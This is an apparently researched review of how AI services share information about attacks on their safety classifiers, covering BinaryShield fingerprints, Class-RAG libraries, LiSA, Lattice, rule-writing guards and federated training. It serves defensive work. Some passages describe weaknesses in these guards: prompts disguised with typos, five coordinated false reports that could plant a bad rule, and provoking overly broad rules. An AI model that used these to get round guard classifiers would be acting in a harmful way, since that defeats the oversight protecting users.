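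### How BinaryShield fingerprints an attack

Microsoft runs several AI services that can't show one another their users' prompts. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe a way for one service to tell the others what an attack looked like:

1. **Redact.** Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders, so "Email Ana Ruiz the payroll file" becomes "Email [PERSON] the payroll file".
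2. **Embed.** An encoder turns the redacted text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. One version uses 768 numbers.
3. **Keep only the signs.** Each positive number becomes 1 and every other number becomes 0. For example, (0.31, −0.12, 0.05, −0.44) becomes 1010.
4. **Flip bits at random.** The service keeps each bit with probability p and flips it otherwise.
5. **Compare.** Other services fingerprint their own prompts in the same way and count the positions where two fingerprints differ, which is the Hamming distance. A small distance suggests a match.

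The other services report back only how many matches they found. Each match is a real example that the service already holds, so its staff can read it, label it and use it to retrain their own classifier.

A per-bit privacy budget, α, sets the amount of noise:

p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

With α = 2, the service flips about 12% of the bits, or 92 of the 768. Two fingerprints of the same prompt then differ in about 161 bits, because each has its own random flips. Two random fingerprints differ in about 384 bits. The fingerprints of a prompt and its paraphrase usually differ by a number between these two.

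### Finding paraphrases in a large log

To test this, Gill and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite known attacks and checked whether fingerprints could distinguish pairs made up of an attack and its paraphrase from pairs of unrelated harmless prompts. With α = 2, BinaryShield reached an F1 of 0.94, while SimHash, an older fingerprinting method that compares wording more than meaning, reached 0.77. When GPT-4o changed only ten words, both methods were almost perfect.

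An F1 of 0.94 is less impressive for searching a log. The test had equal numbers of matching and unrelated pairs, and the reported precision and recall imply that about 8% of the unrelated pairs counted as matches. At that rate, searching 100,000 harmless prompts for one attack would return about 8,000 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more paraphrases.

In a second test, Gill and colleagues ranked the results instead of using the threshold. They mixed paraphrased attacks with real chatbot prompts, 100,000 in total, and searched for each original.

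| | BinaryShield | Full embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt ranked first | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Correct prompt in the top five | 92.9% | 96.5% |
| Time to search for 968 attacks | 0.38 seconds | 14.52 seconds |

This would be good enough for an analyst who can read five candidates per search. However, every search in the test had a correct match, so the test didn't measure how easily an analyst could tell that a log contains no match, which would be the usual result for a new attack.

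### What the random flips guarantee

The random flips provide differential privacy, but BinaryShield's privacy budget of 2 applies to a single bit, and a different prompt could change every bit. The worst-case budget for the whole 768-bit fingerprint is therefore 768 × 2 = 1,536. Even a budget of 6 gives little protection in the worst case, so a budget of 1,536 provides almost no formal guarantee. The reported storage sizes imply that the large-log test used 3,072 bits, which would raise the worst-case budget to 6,144.

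The worst case applies only to prompts that differ in every bit. Two unrelated prompts differ in about half of the bits, which gives a budget of about 768. Two very similar prompts might differ in ten bits, which gives a budget of 20 and is still too high to offer much protection.

Because of this weakness, anyone with the same encoder can check whether a fingerprint came from a particular message. The fingerprint would differ in about 92 bits from the correct message's fingerprint before noise was added, and in about 384 bits from an unrelated message's. These figures vary by only 10 or 15 bits by chance, so a correct guess is obvious. If the service fingerprints the same prompt five times with fresh noise each time, taking the most common value of each bit leaves only about 11 bits wrong.

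Redaction helps because the fingerprint no longer depends on the user's name. But redaction software can miss details, and a message about a rare illness may identify someone without naming them. Harmless messages are at risk too, because the service also fingerprints messages its classifier flags by mistake.

Adding enough noise for a meaningful guarantee would make the fingerprints useless. At α = 0.1, which still totals 307 over 3,072 bits, the correct prompt never ranked first in a log of 50,000. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in private document search. By its calculation, a total budget of 16 for a 256-bit code, with a small δ, would require flipping 46.1% of the bits. Search quality was then 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.54 for two other kinds of noise.

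Those alternatives add noise before the step that keeps only the signs, and they give a weaker privacy guarantee. They hide small differences between similar queries but not the general topic. That might be acceptable for attack fingerprints, which are meant to reveal what kind of attack a service has seen.

### Whether anyone can recover the text

A fingerprint with a weak formal guarantee may still be unreadable, because confirming a guess is much easier than reconstructing an unknown message. Full embeddings, however, are certainly unsafe to share. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions exactly, apart from capital letters and spacing, from the embeddings of one OpenAI model. The attack in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), which works on different encoders without separate training for each,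 recovered sensitive information from more than 80% of the Enron emails tested.

Keeping only the signs removes much of the information that these attacks use. Milder rounding can also help. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), storing each number as an 8-bit integer sharply reduced how much text a standard attack recovered. But according to the paper, an attacker who knows about the rounding could train for it. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) showed that this kind of adaptation works against random noise. Its attack first estimates the original embedding and then reconstructs the text. It scored about 154% higher than a standard attack on BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases.

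Gill and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could reconstruct prompts from BinaryShield fingerprints, and they assume that attackers never see the fingerprints. Hua and colleagues ran the closest test, attacking full embeddings, binary codes and binary codes with noise. The noisy codes substantially reduced both text recovery and correct guesses about sensitive attributes. But their codes came from a specially trained model and used a different kind of noise from BinaryShield's, so BinaryShield could be easier or harder to attack.

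Until someone tests this, companies should treat the fingerprints as confidential data. That is easier between services run by one company than between competitors.

### Updating a library of examples

A classifier can also look up examples of an attack instead of learning them in training. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind from Meta. For each new prompt, the system finds the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones in a library. An 8-billion-parameter classifier then reads the prompt together with those examples and short explanations of their labels. A team covers a new attack by adding examples to the library, which Chen and colleagues say takes minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

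They tested the system on I2P++, a set of image-generator prompts that differed from the system's training data. They measured AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of recall and is 1.0 for a perfect classifier. The original library scored 0.229. Adding 1,691 examples from I2P++ and another dataset raised the score to 0.791 without retraining. On prompts disguised with typing errors, odd spacing and similar tricks, the added examples raised AUPRC from 0.235 to 0.677.

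The test probably overstates how well a few examples would work against a new attack, because the added examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts. All the safe prompts in I2P++ were captions for ordinary photographs, while the unsafe ones came from a different collection. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising which collection a prompt belongs to.

The library contains prompts, labels and explanations as plain text, so copying it between deployments would expose whatever the prompts contain. A shared library would need redacted or synthetic examples. A mislabelled entry would also immediately affect how similar prompts are classified, with no averaging to weaken its effect. But a moderator can find and delete the entry, which is impossible once an example has changed a model's weights.

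### Turning reported mistakes into rules

More recent systems turn individual mistakes into general rules. LiSA (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), from Google and Seoul National University, leaves the guard model unchanged and collects mistakes that users report. At the end of each day, a larger language model writes broad rules from the new reports. When similar cases have opposite labels, LiSA adds narrower rules to distinguish them. For example, sharing information with a colleague may be fine for routine work but not when the information includes a client's insurance details.

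LiSA uses a broad rule only after enough reports support it. If s reports support a rule and none contradict it, its confidence is:

0.05^(1 / (s + 1))

This is a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right, and the default minimum is 0.55. Four supporting reports give 0.549, which is just too low, and five give 0.607. If one report contradicts the rule, it takes about seven supporting reports to reach the minimum.

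Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 cases a day, on two privacy benchmarks and one about harmful agent tasks. The table shows the F1 score at the end of the simulation, averaged over both classes and measured on separate test cases.

| Method | Correct reports | 20% of reports mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Looking up similar past mistakes | 0.891 | 0.863 |
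| Broad rules used without a confidence check | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Broad rules worked better than individual examples when the reports were correct, but not when a fifth of them were mislabelled. Much of LiSA's resistance to these errors comes from its confidence check. Without this check, its score with mislabelled reports fell to 0.854.

In the simulation, LiSA learned about every mistake, whereas real users report only some and rarely report their own jailbreaks. The wrong labels were also random, so the simulation did not test coordinated false reports. Five people coordinating such reports could get a bad rule past the default check, so an operator would need other protection against organised abuse.

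Lattice, a system from the company Distyl AI, starts with 100 labelled conversations and writes rules as prompts for a small language model. It tests the rules in simulated conversations, rewrites inaccurate rules and merges similar ones. *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system ended with six rules, which scored an F1 of 91% on 652 new conversations, compared with 87% for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. Building the rules took 46 minutes and cost about $20. But the rules flagged about 10% of harmless conversations, which is too many for most products.

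Lattice can then look for gaps in its rules, without labels, by comparing them with a general-purpose safety check. On 100 conversations about ethics, it found eight that only the general check had flagged. It created 24 attack variations and made five changes to its rules, and F1 rose from 86% to 93%. This may overstate the improvement, since the published algorithm scores the new rules on the same conversations in which it searched for gaps. The method also can't find an attack that both the rules and the general check miss.

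### How much the rules do on their own

*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) describes the Self-Improving Safety Framework, which combines rules with an AI judge. GPT-4o checks every answer before the user sees it. When it finds a harmful answer, another model writes a rule to block similar requests. Some rules match patterns of words, and others block requests whose embeddings are close to that of a known attack.

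Averaged over five trials, 0.27% of 520 harmful requests produced a harmful answer that reached the user. Each trial started with no rules and ended with about 240. But the judge would have stopped most of these attacks without any rules. In a better test of the rules, Slater created them from 260 requests, froze them and tested them on 260 new requests. The rules blocked 178, or 68.5%. The judge caught 81 of the remaining 82.

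All the requests came from AdvBench, a collection of direct harmful instructions, many of them similar. Slater didn't test disguised requests or attacks spread over several messages, and the rules might catch far fewer of those.

The rules are useful mainly because checking them takes about 11 to 15 milliseconds, while the judge takes around a second. Harmless requests usually match no rule, so they still have to wait for the judge.

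The rules also wrongly blocked 4.38% of harmless requests on average. One rule blocks text in which "crack", "bypass", "hack" or "decrypt" comes shortly before "passwords" or "security". It would block someone asking how to stop burglars who bypass security cameras. Slater points out that attackers could provoke overly broad rules to make the service less useful. Operators can review and switch off rules, but the study didn't test this kind of attack.

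Slater ran one small test of whether rules created for one model protect another, using attacks that had succeeded against the other model. Rules created for a Mistral model stopped the only such attack on a Gemma model. Gemma's rules stopped none of three attacks on Mistral, and rules from a Phi model stopped one of the three. These are far too few attacks to estimate how well rules transfer, but this is the only test of transfer in these three studies.

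Rules can also reveal private information. For example, a rule about a confidential project may mention the project. A person can read and edit a rule before sharing it, which isn't possible with a model update. Keeping the rules local doesn't guarantee privacy either, because all three systems sent text to language models through outside services. A deployment that forbids this would have to run its own model.

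### Choosing between these methods and federated training

For one clearly recognisable attack, sharing a redacted example is probably the best first step. People at every site can read it, test their classifier on rewordings and add a temporary rule if the classifier misses them. If no one can safely redact the example, services that trust one another can reasonably share a fingerprint instead. Neither method requires training a model together, so small deployments without graphics processors can take part.

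Federated training makes more sense when the useful information is spread across thousands of private examples and is hard to put into words. For instance, hospitals might want a classifier to stop flagging ordinary medical questions, or several sites might see gradual changes in how people phrase harmful requests. Writing a rule for each variation would be slow, and the rules would become hard to maintain.

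The methods can also be combined. A fingerprint can help sites find their own examples of an attack, and a temporary rule can block the attack until the next training run. No published study appears to have compared these approaches with federated training on the same attacks, so the table is based on separate experiments and on how each method works.

| Method | What leaves the site | Speed | Response to new attacks | Exposure to bad contributions |
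|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints (BinaryShield) | A noisy binary code, possibly with details such as region and tools used | Seconds to search a log, plus time for review | Finds paraphrases of a reported attack | A false fingerprint can trigger false alerts, but sites can withdraw it |
| Shared example library (like Class-RAG) | Redacted or synthetic examples with labels | Minutes to hours | Helps with prompts similar to the new examples | One wrong example affects similar prompts at once, but is easy to delete |
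| Rules (LiSA, Lattice, Self-Improving Safety Framework) | Nothing if the rules and the model that writes them stay local; otherwise rules or logged text | Seconds to a day | Needs a user, judge or general check to notice the attack first | False reports or deliberate provocation can create bad rules, but people can read them |
| Redacted pooling | Redacted examples for central training | About a day with a pipeline like Sangfor's | Can learn an attack from a few real examples and synthetic variations | Reviewers can inspect the examples, but a few bad ones may still create a blind spot |
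| Federated training | Model updates, or only their sum with secure aggregation | Minutes of training for FGLGuard in simulation, longer for large guards, plus testing | Can dilute an attack that only one site has seen | Bad updates are hard to recognise, especially with secure aggregation |
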